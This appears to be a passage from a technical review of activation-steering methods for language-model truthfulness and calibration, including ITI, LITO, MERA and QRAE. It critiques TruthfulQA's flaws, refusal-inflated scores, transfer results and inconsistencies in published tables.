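| with fine-tuning | 47.1% | 36.1% | 24.2% | 2.10 |
| with few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% | – |
| with ITI | 49.1% | 43.5% | 25.9% | 2.48 |
| with few-shot prompting and ITI | 53.5% | 51.4% | 32.5% | – |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 32.5% | 27.8% | 2.56 |
| with ITI | 66.6% | 65.1% | 31.9% | 2.92 |
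| Vicuna | 55.6% | 51.5% | 33.3% | 2.63 |
| with ITI | 88.6% | 74.0% | 38.9% | 3.36 |

ITI raised Alpaca's combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 32.5% to 65.1%. People usually cite these figures as truthfulness alone, as Li and colleagues do in their abstract. The distinction hardly matters for Alpaca, because nearly all of its answers were informative with or without the edit.

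Vicuna's informative share, calculated by dividing its combined score by its truthful share, fell from about 93% to 84%. If every answer that stopped being informative became a truthful refusal, refusals would account for up to 9 of the 33 points that Vicuna gained in truthfulness, and up to 8 of the 17.5 points, or nearly half, that LLaMA-7B gained. The prompt also made refusing easy. IBM's guide to the method, *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, notes that Li and colleagues placed an instruction before each question telling the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain.

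With ITI, the share of LLaMA's free-form answers that were truthful rose from 31.6% to 49.1%, but its multiple-choice accuracy (MC1) rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%. The model can't refuse or hedge in the multiple-choice test. It has to assign the true answer a higher probability than the false ones. With more labelled data, MC1 reached 28.8% in the comparison of directions, and Alpaca and Vicuna gained four to six points. These gains are still far smaller than the free-form ones, which suggests that ITI changes how a model answers more than which claims it assigns a high probability.

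Few-shot prompting did better than ITI on LLaMA-7B and needed no access to the activations. Adding ITI to the few-shot prompt raised the combined score by another 1.9 points. That gain is useful if the prompt can't be improved further, but it is much smaller than the headline figure.

Li and colleagues then applied the vectors they had learned from TruthfulQA, with the same settings, to three other tests. Two of them, Natural Questions (real search queries) and TriviaQA (trivia), have no answer options, so they had GPT-4 write plausible false answers as alternatives to the correct ones. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. These gains are modest, but they are the best evidence in the paper that the direction is related to truth in general. None of these tests rewards refusing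 to answer, and MMLU's questions and answer options come from different writers than TruthfulQA's.

### What the edit costs

Cross-entropy is the negative log-likelihood of a text, averaged over its tokens. Its exponential, perplexity, is easier to interpret. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

ITI raised LLaMA-7B's cross-entropy from 2.16 to 2.48, and therefore its perplexity from 8.7 to 11.9. It raised Vicuna's cross-entropy from 2.63 to 3.36 and its perplexity from 13.9 to 28.8, so Vicuna was in effect choosing among more than twice as many tokens. Fine-tuning LLaMA on the same 5% of the data instead lowered its cross-entropy slightly.

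Higher perplexity doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. A model that becomes more cautious will predict casual web text less well, and LLaMA's accuracy on MMLU rose with the edit. But the change to Vicuna is large, and web text has little to do with misconceptions, so the edit clearly affects far more than truthfulness. This change also matters for calibration, because token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities that the edit changes.

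### What TruthfulQA measures

Nearly all of the evidence for ITI comes from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which has known flaws. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that much of the multiple-choice version can be answered without the question, using two simple tricks. One is to rule out any option that implies another, since only one can be right. If "the song is about smoking weed" were true, "the song is about smoking marijuana" would be too, so both must be false. The other is to pick the odd one out. Together, the tricks could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy. When Turner had a Gemini model apply them with the questions hidden, it got about two thirds right.

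Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) replied in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* with a version that offers one true and one false answer, so there is no odd one out. They also defended the older results, noting that nearly all the models they tried scored higher with two options than with the original set, which would be unexpected if the extra options had been giving the answer away. They add that the original scoring method calculates the probability of each answer without showing the model the others, so it can't compare them.

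ITI's multiple-choice results used that original method, so Turner's tricks probably didn't inflate them. A bigger problem for ITI is that the wording of the answers can reveal which ones are true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of each answer, including its length, amount of hedging and number of negations. Without the question or any knowledge of the world, the classifier separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy on the new two-option version. It relied mostly on negation. By their count, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

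A language model can do better still. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that models can often answer popular multiple-choice benchmarks without the questions. Namjoo and colleagues cite a model from that work, a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, that picked TruthfulQA's true answers 83% of the time from the options alone. Much of that 83% may be ordinary knowledge, since "The watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system" is recognisably true without any question, so the result is less damning than it looks. Such knowledge can't explain the results from the six surface features.

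For a method that learns its direction from these answers, the imbalance goes straight into the vector. Suppose that truth moves a head's average activation by a vector $t$, and that opening with a negation moves it by $n$. If the answers in the training data are as unbalanced as those Namjoo and colleagues counted, then

$$\mu_T - \mu_F = t + (0.25 - 0.06)\,n = t + 0.19\,n.$$

If the head responds five times as strongly to negation as to truth, the negation and truth parts of the direction are about equal, and ITI pushes the model toward flat denial nearly as hard as toward truth. Flat denial is often the right answer to questions about misconceptions, so both parts would raise the benchmark score. Li and colleagues held out some of the questions for testing, but this doesn't remove the problem, because the test answers have the same style as the training answers.

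Readers raised a similar worry when Li and colleagues announced the paper on a discussion forum. One thought that much of the improvement looked stylistic, as if the edit had made the model imitate a more careful person who sticks to facts and avoids the benchmark's traps. The same reader guessed that the automatic judge had misgraded 10% to 20% of the answers, a higher error rate than Lin and colleagues had measured. Li and colleagues never claimed to have found a clean representation of truth. The transfer results make it unlikely that style explains all of the improvement, but they are too small to rule out that it explains most of it.

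IBM's rerun on LLaMA-7B gives a rough check on whether ITI favours a style of answer. With the same 48 heads and a strength of 15, overall MC1 rose from 27.5% to 34.0%, though this total is inflated because IBM had trained the vectors on 797 of the 817 test questions. Accuracy rose from 27% to 73% on superstitions and from 19% to 52% on myths and fairy tales, where the true answer is often that nothing happens. It fell from seven right out of fifteen to one on questions that invite confusion between two places, where the true and false answers are both just names. These results fit the idea that ITI favours a style of answer. But accuracy on conspiracy theories fell from 60% to 44%, which doesn't fit, since the true answer there is often a denial. Some of these changes are probably chance because each topic has so few questions.

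### Later replications

Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic retest of ITI, on seven models, in *REAL*. They also tested their own way of choosing heads, in which they replaced the linear probe with a small network trained to compress each head's activations into a short code. They then ranked the heads by how well these codes distinguish true answers from false ones. Both methods shift activations in the direction from the average for false answers to the average for true ones, so the last two columns of the table differ mainly in which 48 heads are changed. All figures are MC1 scores.

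| Model | No edit | ITI | ITI with REAL's heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.5% | 27.4% | 34.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 26.9% | 32.9% | 39.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 28.5% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 35.4% | 35.0% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6% | 36.7% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 30.7% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2% | 24.5% | 44.4% |

ITI improved accuracy for the three models that started below 30% but not for the four that started above 35%. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy almost to chance. The same pattern held for free-form answers judged by GPT-5-mini, where ITI raised the share of truthful answers from 33% to 55% on Llama-2-7B-Chat but lowered it from 76% to 57% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

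Zhan and colleagues suspect that ITI didn't help the newer Llama and Qwen models because they use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share part of their computation. This can't be the full explanation, because ITI didn't help Llama-2-13B-Chat either, and that model doesn't use grouped-query attention. The last column also shows that the same kind of edit works on the Qwen models when it changes other heads, so the probes seem to be picking the wrong ones. REAL also differs from ITI in that it scales each head's shift by the head's score, but turning this scaling off on Llama-2-7B-Chat changed accuracy by only 0.1 points with 48 heads.

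The two selections barely overlap in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, even though both methods select heads for their ability to distinguish true answers from false ones. Probe accuracy doesn't rank heads reliably when many have nearly the same score. In IBM's rerun on LLaMA-7B, the second- to tenth-best heads all scored between 76.2% and 77.2%. Noise can easily change the order of scores that close, and there is more noise with less data. When Zhan and colleagues halved the training data, MC1 with ITI fell from 36.7% to 28.3% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

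Li and colleagues found that changing selected heads works better than changing all of them, and Zhan and colleagues later measured how quickly the benefit disappears as more heads are edited. Llama-2-7B-Chat scores 28.5% without an edit. With ITI, it scored 31.4% when ten heads were edited and 33.9% with 30, but only 25.2% with 100 and 17.8% with all 1,024, which is worse than guessing.

A smaller test suggests the same for newer models. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, reimplemented ITI on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried three strengths on 100 questions. At the best strength, 56% of answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 59% without the edit. Truthfulness rose by two points and informativeness fell by four. A difference of three questions in a hundred could easily be chance, and the strengths ran only from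 0.5 to 5, which is weak if Sun's scale matches that of Li and colleagues. So the test doesn't show that ITI harms this model, but it makes gains as large as Alpaca's look unlikely. Asking the model to reason before answering, which needs no access to its internals, raised the score from 61% to 73% on 200 questions.

Sun also shows that scores depend heavily on the judge model and the grading prompt. The unedited model scored 59% with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, 83% with the same judge and a different grading prompt, and 70% with Qwen-235B. Those gaps are as large as most of the improvements that papers on truthfulness report. Nobody can reproduce the 2023 grading exactly, because OpenAI has retired the models behind the original judges. Scores are therefore not comparable across papers, and only changes within a single paper are very informative.

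Using a single direction for all questions may be another weakness. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, found that true and false answers each form several separate clusters of activations within a head. A shift between the overall averages therefore points toward a region where few real activations lie, and Wang and colleagues report that it can make a model refuse everything. Their method pairs each false cluster with a true one and, at each token, picks the pair that best suits the current activation. Across six models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, this improved the combined score on TruthfulQA by an average of 9.9% over the best of the fixed-direction methods, which included ITI.

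## Choosing the strength of the shift and when to abstain

ITI shifts activations equally hard on every question, so the shift can be too weak to correct one answer and strong enough to spoil another. In *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression*, Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat at five strengths from 5 to 25 on real search queries. The strengths that produced a right answer differed between questions, and none produced one for "What flag is red and has a gold star?"

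There are theoretical reasons to expect this. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified language model and checked the predictions on eleven real ones. As the strength grows, most tokens become more likely up to some point and then less likely, as a few other tokens take over. The position of the peak depends on the prompt, so no single strength is best for all prompts. With a very large shift, the steering vector swamps everything else in the residual stream, and the model predicts the same tokens whatever the prompt was. For small shifts, cross-entropy on general text rises with the square of the strength:

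$$\Delta \mathrm{CE} \approx c\,\alpha^2, \qquad c \ge 0.$$

Doubling a small shift therefore roughly quadruples the damage. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always harms general performance, but their proof assumes a model that has learned its training data perfectly, so any change can only make its predictions worse. The proof doesn't show that steering hurts on questions the model gets wrong.

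Better units make the strength of the shift easier to choose, but they don't help decide which questions need a shift. ITI scales the shift to each head's normal variation, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets it as a fraction of the activation's length, so that a given strength means the same in every layer and model.

### Accuracy and coverage

When no strength of the shift produces a right answer, the model can still decline to answer. Coverage is the share of questions it answers. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right, and it declines the 40 it is least confident about, 15 of which it would have got right. Its coverage is then 60%, and its accuracy on the questions it answers is 75% (45 of 60).

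| Policy | Coverage | Accuracy when answering | Right | Right or declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Decline the 40 least confident | 60% | 75% | 45 | 85 |
| Decline 40 at random | 60% | 60% | 36 | 76 |

Declining the least confident answers avoids 25 errors but loses 15 right answers, which is worthwhile if an error does more than 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The benefit depends on discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and temperature scaling can't improve that. The last column uses TruthfulQA's measure of truthfulness, which counts refusals as truthful, so even random refusals raise the score.

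Real trade-offs can be much worse than the one in the table. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each. When it had to answer, it got 63.7% right. When a prompt urged caution and let it decline, it declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, a gain of about five points. If it was equally accurate on those remaining questions in both rounds, it got about 60% of the declined questions right when it had to answer them.

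### Choosing among several answers

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' method, LITO, generates an answer at each of five strengths and trains a classifier to judge them. It works as follows:

1. Generate answers with ITI at strengths 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25.
2. For each answer, average the last layer's activations over all its tokens.
3. Feed the five averages, in order of strength, to an LSTM, a small network that reads sequences. It estimates the probability that each answer is right.
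4. Discard every answer with an estimate of 0.5 or less. From the rest, return the one with the highest token-probability confidence, adjusted for length.
5. If none is left, return "I have no comment".

The LSTM learns from answers that another model has marked right or wrong. For the three datasets with short answers, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used 3,000 extra training questions each. For TruthfulQA they had only 408, which they also used to find the steering directions. LITO's candidates don't include the unedited answer, so if every shift makes a right answer wrong, the best it can do is abstain. It also takes five times as long as ITI.

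To score the results, they combined $A$, the share of questions answered correctly, with $T$, the share either answered correctly or declined:

$$\mathrm{TA} = \sqrt{T \times A}.$$

The table gives this score, multiplied by 100, for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The ITI column uses whichever strength worked best on each dataset. The next column applies a simple rule to the same five answers: return the most confident one if its confidence exceeds 0.6, and otherwise decline.

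| Dataset | No edit | ITI | Confidence rule | LITO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.2 | 31.7 | 33.5 | 38.8 |
| SciQ | 65.4 | 66.1 | 65.8 | 66.2 |
| TriviaQA | 70.0 | 70.7 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.1 | 49.9 | 49.4 | 49.6 |

LITO beat ITI in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, and it also beat the confidence rule in 18. Its average gain over ITI was about 8 points on two GPT-2 models but only 2.7 on Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. ITI may also have performed worse than it could have, because Fatahi Bayat and colleagues describe using the probe's weights as the steering direction, which Li and colleagues had found less effective than the difference between averages.

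The TA score also rewards refusing. If a model answers every question and gets a share $a$ of them right, with $a$ below one half, it can raise its score by declining questions at random. The best it can reach this way is

$$\mathrm{TA}_{\max} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{a}{1-a}}.$$

On Natural Questions, GPT2-large scored 15.4 with ITI and 27.2 with LITO. Random refusals could have raised the ITI score to 21.3 at most, so LITO's classifier clearly helps, but up to half of the gain could come from refusing more often. For Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same dataset, at most a third of the gain could come from random refusals.

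Fatahi Bayat and colleagues plot truthfulness and accuracy separately, and the gap between them is the share of questions declined. A later test in *Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer idea of how high this share can be. With LITO, about 38% of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's answers on TruthfulQA were uninformative, compared with 11% without any edit. Truthfulness rose from 69.5% to 84.6%, but the combined truthful-and-informative score fell from 62.0% to 52.6%.

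### Steering only when an error is likely

Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, use a probe to decide whether to steer and how strongly. Their method, MERA, edits the residual stream instead of individual heads. They use "abstention" to mean leaving the activations unchanged. The model still answers every question, so coverage stays at 100%.

The probe is a linear regression that predicts the model's error, defined as one minus the probability of the right answer. For an activation $h$, it predicts an error of $w \cdot h$. Given a threshold $\tau$, MERA looks for the smallest shift $v$ that brings the predicted error down to the threshold:

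$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot (h+v) \le \tau.$$

If the predicted error is already low enough, the smallest shift is zero. Otherwise the shortest route runs along $w$, because moving sideways makes the shift longer without changing the prediction. A shift of $c\,w$ changes the prediction by $c\,\lVert w \rVert^2$, so the solution is

$$v^\star = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } w \cdot h \le \tau,\\[4pt] \dfrac{\tau - w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w & \text{if } w \cdot h > \tau. \end{cases}$$

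Suppose that $w = (0.3, 0.4)$, $h = (1, 1)$ and $\tau = 0.4$. The predicted error is 0.7, and the shift is $-1.2\,w = (-0.36, -0.48)$, which lowers it to exactly 0.4. An activation with a predicted error of 0.5 gets a shift one third as long. (A shorter version of the formula in the paper has a sign error. Taken literally, it would steer only the activations that need no edit.)

MERA applies this rule to every token in every layer. To choose $\tau$, it tries ten values on 210 to 250 labelled questions that the probe hasn't seen. It accepts a value only if accuracy rises by more than

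$$b = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $K$ is the number of values tried, $N$ the number of questions and $\delta$ the accepted risk of a mistake. MERA picks the accepted value with the largest gain. If it accepts none, it doesn't steer on that task at all. With ten values, 250 questions and the 1% risk that Hedström and colleagues chose, the margin is 12.3 percentage points.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a threshold chosen this way improves average accuracy on new questions from the same source. It doesn't extend to individual answers, other tasks or the model's general abilities. The proof also has a gap, because it assumes a performance score between 0 and 1, but Hedström and colleagues apply it to the change in accuracy, which can be −1, 0 or 1 for a single question. With that range, the same inequality requires a margin twice as wide, or about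 25 points.

The experiments seem to have used a looser rule than the paper describes. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B already answered 90% of the test questions in a sentiment task correctly, which left little room for a gain of 12 points. MERA still steered the model, and accuracy rose by two points.

Hedström and colleagues tested six models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on five tasks: yes/no questions about financial news, spam detection, financial sentiment and two sets of MMLU questions. They read the answers in two ways, giving 60 results. MERA improved accuracy in 24, changed nothing in 34 and lowered it slightly in two. On MMLU, it improved only 3 of the 24 results. Fixed-strength steering was much less predictable. When it used the weights of a true/false probe as the direction, it removed most errors in some cases and reduced accuracy to zero in others.

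MERA's largest gains are less impressive than they look. On spam detection, it raised the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B from 11% to a little over 88%, but 86% of the messages have the same label, so always giving that label would score 86%. The edit may simply have switched the model from one default answer to the other. MERA's main strength is that it rarely did harm, at least on the tasks for which it had labelled questions.

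### Fitting the edit to the question

LITO and MERA vary the strength but keep a fixed set of directions. Liao and colleagues' method, QRAE, chooses the heads, direction and strength separately for each question. It trains two small networks on questions with known true and false answers and leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

The first network selects heads. For each training question, QRAE records a head's activations for the true answers and for the false ones, and measures how far apart the two groups are relative to their spread:

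$$s_h = \frac{\lVert \mu_T - \mu_F \rVert^2}{V_T + V_F + \varepsilon}.$$

Here $\mu_T$ and $\mu_F$ are the averages for that question, $V_T$ and $V_F$ are the average squared distances from those averages, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns to predict this score from the head's activation, so QRAE needs no labelled answers for a new question. QRAE then edits the 48 heads with the highest predicted scores.

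The second network starts from the average difference between true and false answers, as ITI does, and adjusts this direction according to the head's current activation. Training first rewards adjustments that favour true answers over false ones more than the unadjusted direction does, then rewards those that favour the best answer over the other true ones. The strength of the shift for each head is 20 times that head's predicted score.

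Liao and colleagues trained on half of TruthfulQA and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves. The table shows their results for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. HPR, the strongest of the other methods, rotates activations instead of adding a vector.

| Method | Truthful | Informative | Combined | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 69.5% | 89.2% | 62.0% | 39.1% |
| Few-shot prompting | 67.4% | 98.4% | 66.4% | 41.4% |
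| ITI | 79.8% | 86.4% | 69.0% | 41.1% |
| HPR | 85.1% | 92.2% | 78.5% | 50.1% |
| QRAE | 89.6% | 95.0% | 85.1% | 63.3% |

Refusals don't explain QRAE's combined score of 85.1%. With QRAE, the model gave replies such as "I have no comment" to 36 of the 817 questions, or 4.4%, and the benchmark expects such a reply to 56 of them. QRAE also raised multiple-choice accuracy by 24 points, while ITI raised it by only two.

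Most of the improvement comes from the second network, which adjusts the direction. Adjusting the direction without the new head selection gave a combined score of 83.3%, while choosing heads for each question but keeping the average direction gave 74.2%. Adaptive strength also seems to matter less than the direction. Another method, ACT, shifts an activation further when its probe score is lower (*One Token Can Be Enough*, 2026). It scored 72.6% in Liao and colleagues' comparison, although it also uses several directions.

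The second network makes QRAE closer to a small fine-tuning method than to ITI. ITI only averages activations, while QRAE trains directly on the probabilities of the benchmark's answers. QRAE can therefore learn the style of TruthfulQA's true answers in addition to anything it learns about truth, and testing on the other half of the benchmark can't reveal this.

### Moving to new kinds of question

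Liao and colleagues also trained QRAE on one dataset and tested it on others without further tuning. The figures are gains in MC1, in percentage points, over the unedited LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct.

| Tested on | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on Natural Questions | Trained on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 24.2 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Natural Questions | 5.2 | 17.2 | 6.7 |
| TriviaQA | 3.7 | 8.8 | 14.5 |

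Every combination shows a gain, so QRAE learns something that applies beyond its training data. But the average gain drops from 18.6 points on the training dataset to 6.4 on the others, so about two thirds of the benefit is specific to the training dataset. Training on TruthfulQA transfers worst. All three datasets consist of short factual questions, so they don't test a large change of subject or format.

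LITO shows a similar pattern. When Fatahi Bayat and colleagues trained it on TriviaQA, it did nearly as well on other datasets as versions trained on those datasets, but it transferred poorly when trained on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA's small training set and full-sentence answers may be part of the reason. However, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, report that probes trained on TruthfulQA transferred well to other factual questions. These probes had a different task, which was to detect whether a model abandons a right answer when a user expresses doubt.

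MERA avoids the problem by training a new probe and choosing a new threshold for every task, which requires labelled questions each time. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a method that detects unfamiliar prompts without labels by comparing each prompt's activation with a reference set. The method weakens the shift for unusual prompts and turns steering off for any prompt more unusual than everything in the set. This limits the damage from an unsuitable edit but doesn't find a better edit.

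### Uncertainty or a learned rule

When LITO declines to answer, its classifier has rejected all five answers and the program returns a fixed sentence. The language model doesn't make this decision. The classifier reads the model's activations, so it can use any information about uncertainty they contain. But it learned from labels which activations go with wrong answers, and it may have learned which topics the model tends to get wrong.

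Unlike the model's own confidence, a rule learned from labels can reject an answer the model is sure about. But LITO's classifier is far from reliable. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, it judged 66% to 75% of answers correctly, depending on the dataset.

When models can choose whether to answer, they seem to use their confidence to decide. Kumaran and colleagues measured GPT-4o's token-probability confidence on each question before offering it the option to decline. This confidence was about ten times as strong a predictor of which questions it later declined as the question's difficulty or wording. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

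They then steered Gemma 3 27B, a larger model than those in most steering studies, along a direction meant to represent confidence. The model declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest shift towards low confidence, but only 7.0% under the strongest shift towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. About half of the extra answers were therefore right, so the steering mostly changed how willing the model was to answer, largely regardless of whether it knew the answer.

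This experiment is weaker evidence about confidence than it appears. To find the direction, Kumaran and colleagues compared questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer over the "decline" option with questions on which it only barely preferred one. The direction captures reluctance to decline as well as confidence in the answer, so it isn't surprising that steering along it changes how often the model declines.

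A follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), asked models to answer and state their confidence, and only later let them withdraw the answer. Stated confidence predicted withdrawals better than it predicted errors, while token-probability confidence predicted both about equally well. Models withdrew wrong answers only 3 to 22 percentage points more often than right ones. Withdrawal rates also varied far more between models than accuracy did. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, four models got between 29% and 49% of the questions right but withdrew between 6% and 83% of their answers.

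## Whether truthfulness steering improves calibration

ITI, LITO, MERA and QRAE all aim to change what a model answers. A shift toward truthful answers could also bring confidence closer to accuracy. The CORAL paper (Miao and colleagues) and *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) have data on this because they used ITI as a baseline for their own methods. Both used multiple-choice questions and read confidence from the option probabilities. In this section, ECE is in percentage points.

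### ITI in the CORAL paper

Miao and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Each table cell gives the ECE with few-shot prompting and no edit, followed by the ECE with ITI.

| Test | Mistral | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 18.46 → 17.74 | 16.36 → 15.72 | 22.12 → 21.26 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 3.18 → 11.97 | 10.60 → 15.60 | 4.40 → 16.56 |
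| CommonsenseQA | 15.00 → 16.29 | 12.16 → 13.21 | 15.71 → 17.06 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 8.58 → 26.01 | 4.84 → 14.67 | 6.20 → 18.80 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 32.88 → 12.18 | 28.51 → 10.56 | 29.48 → 10.92 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 11.40 → 11.40 | 17.64 → 17.64 | 17.12 → 17.12 |
| Math-MC (mathematics) | 20.16 → 75.94 | 5.12 → 19.29 | 13.11 → 49.39 |

On MMLU, ITI barely changed ECE and lowered accuracy by two to three points. On RACE, it changed accuracy by at most a tenth of a point but raised ECE by 5 to 12 points. HellaSwag is the only test with a large improvement in ECE, and part of that improvement comes from lower accuracy. Mistral answered 81% of HellaSwag questions correctly without ITI, so overconfidence could account for at most 19 points of its ECE of 32.88. The model must therefore have been underconfident on many questions. Getting more answers wrong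 can lower an underconfident model's ECE, and ITI cut Mistral's accuracy on HellaSwag by seven points.

A bigger problem with these figures is that ITI changes the results in nearly the same proportions across all three models. The ratio of ECE with ITI to few-shot ECE is 0.961 for every model on MMLU, 1.086 on CommonsenseQA, 0.370 on HellaSwag and 3.77 on Math-MC. Every model also kept 91.6% of its few-shot accuracy on HellaSwag and 61.4% on Math-MC. Only Qwen's ECE on RACE clearly breaks the pattern. Three models that differ in training and design would almost never change by ratios that match to three digits, so it is doubtful that all of these figures come from separate runs. The paper doesn't explain the pattern. At best, the table amounts to one test per dataset rather than three.

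At least one entry also can't be right. For Mistral on Math-MC, the table gives an ECE of 75.94 points and a Brier score of 0.52. The paper defines the Brier score as the mean squared error of the model's confidence, which is never smaller than the square of the ECE, so an ECE that high would require a Brier score of at least 0.58. In the row for ITI with Qwen on HellaSwag, the last three scores, which don't include the ECE, repeat numbers from another method's row directly below.

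Miao and colleagues tuned ITI for each model and dataset, choosing 24, 48 or 96 heads and a strength between 0.5 and 3.0. They picked the strength with the lowest ECE on validation questions, which favors ITI as a calibration method. But their description of the setup also raises doubts, because the formula leaves out the standard deviation $\sigma_h$ that Li and colleagues use to scale each head's shift. The strengths are therefore in different units, and a strength of 3 matches the original 15 only for a head with $\sigma_h = 0.2$. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) kept the original strength of 15 and used probes trained on TruthfulQA.

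It is also unclear what the directions represent. The appendix gives TruthfulQA as an example of the training data in one place, but elsewhere describes training the probes on a fifth of each target dataset's training data. If the probes were trained the second way, the directions separate right from wrong answers to exam questions, so the experiment tests ITI's method of editing heads but not steering toward truthfulness.

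### ITI against temperature scaling

Ren and colleagues compared ITI with temperature scaling. They gave the models no worked examples and asked them to answer with a single letter. The unedited model has the same accuracy as the model with temperature scaling. The ± figures show the spread between runs, apparently three per dataset. MedMCQA contains questions from medical entrance exams.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, temperature scaling | Accuracy, ITI | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, ITI |
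|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | MMLU | 66.5% | 66.9% | 6.6 ± 1.7 | 6.1 ± 0.6 |
| | MedMCQA | 56.1% | 56.7% | 5.6 ± 2.6 | 4.5 ± 1.4 |
| | SciQ | 91.7% | 92.5% | 5.8 ± 1.8 | 10.3 ± 0.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | MMLU | 60.1% | 58.5% | 5.7 ± 0.4 | 20.1 ± 11.9 |
| | MedMCQA | 57.5% | 37.5% | 5.6 ± 1.2 | 37.7 ± 22.9 |
| | SciQ | 87.9% | 86.5% | 3.5 ± 1.1 | 3.6 ± 1.8 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 59.9% | 39.8% | 9.0 ± 1.8 | 36.9 ± 26.7 |
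| | MedMCQA | 48.7% | 32.9% | 6.0 ± 3.1 | 39.9 ± 32.8 |
| | SciQ | 86.7% | 57.2% | 7.6 ± 0.5 | 21.0 ± 14.3 |

On Gemma, ITI had a slightly lower ECE than temperature scaling on four of the paper's five datasets, but the difference was at most about one point, less than the spread between runs. On Mistral, ITI lowered MMLU accuracy by 20 points, and if the steered model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was still about 77%. An edit that removes a third of a model's correct answers will usually ruin its calibration too, whichever direction it steers in.

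The setup probably explains much of this. Ren and colleagues write that ITI used a fixed strength, but they don't give its value, the number of heads or the source of the directions. For their own method, which switches off a few attention heads, they searched for the number of heads that gave the lowest ECE while reducing accuracy by at most 1%. The same limit would have ruled out the ITI settings that lowered accuracy by 20 points. A shift of fixed size could also do far more damage in one model than in another if their activations differ in scale, which would fit the contrast between Gemma and Mistral.

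The amount of data may matter as well. In an efficiency comparison, Ren and colleagues fitted every method, including ITI, on 40 MMLU questions. If the main results also used so few, the choice of heads was close to random. A probe with 128 weights can fit almost any labelling of 40 examples perfectly. If eight of them are held out, accuracy on those eight can take only nine values, which is too few to rank 1,024 heads reliably, so different samples would select different heads. This would help explain why ITI's results varied so much between runs.

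Two other established methods also calibrated poorly, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to ITI. Thermometer trains a small network to adjust confidence, and adaptive temperature scaling (ATS) varies the temperature with the input. On MMLU with LLaMA-3.1-8B, their ECEs were 17.2 and 32.7, against 5.7 for ordinary temperature scaling. Thermometer's network takes up about a megabyte, enough for about 250,000 numbers, which is too many to determine from 40 questions. Overfitting is a less convincing explanation for ATS, which stored only 16 bytes. ATS could have matched temperature scaling by using the same temperature for every input, so its much higher error points to a problem with how the researchers fitted or implemented it.

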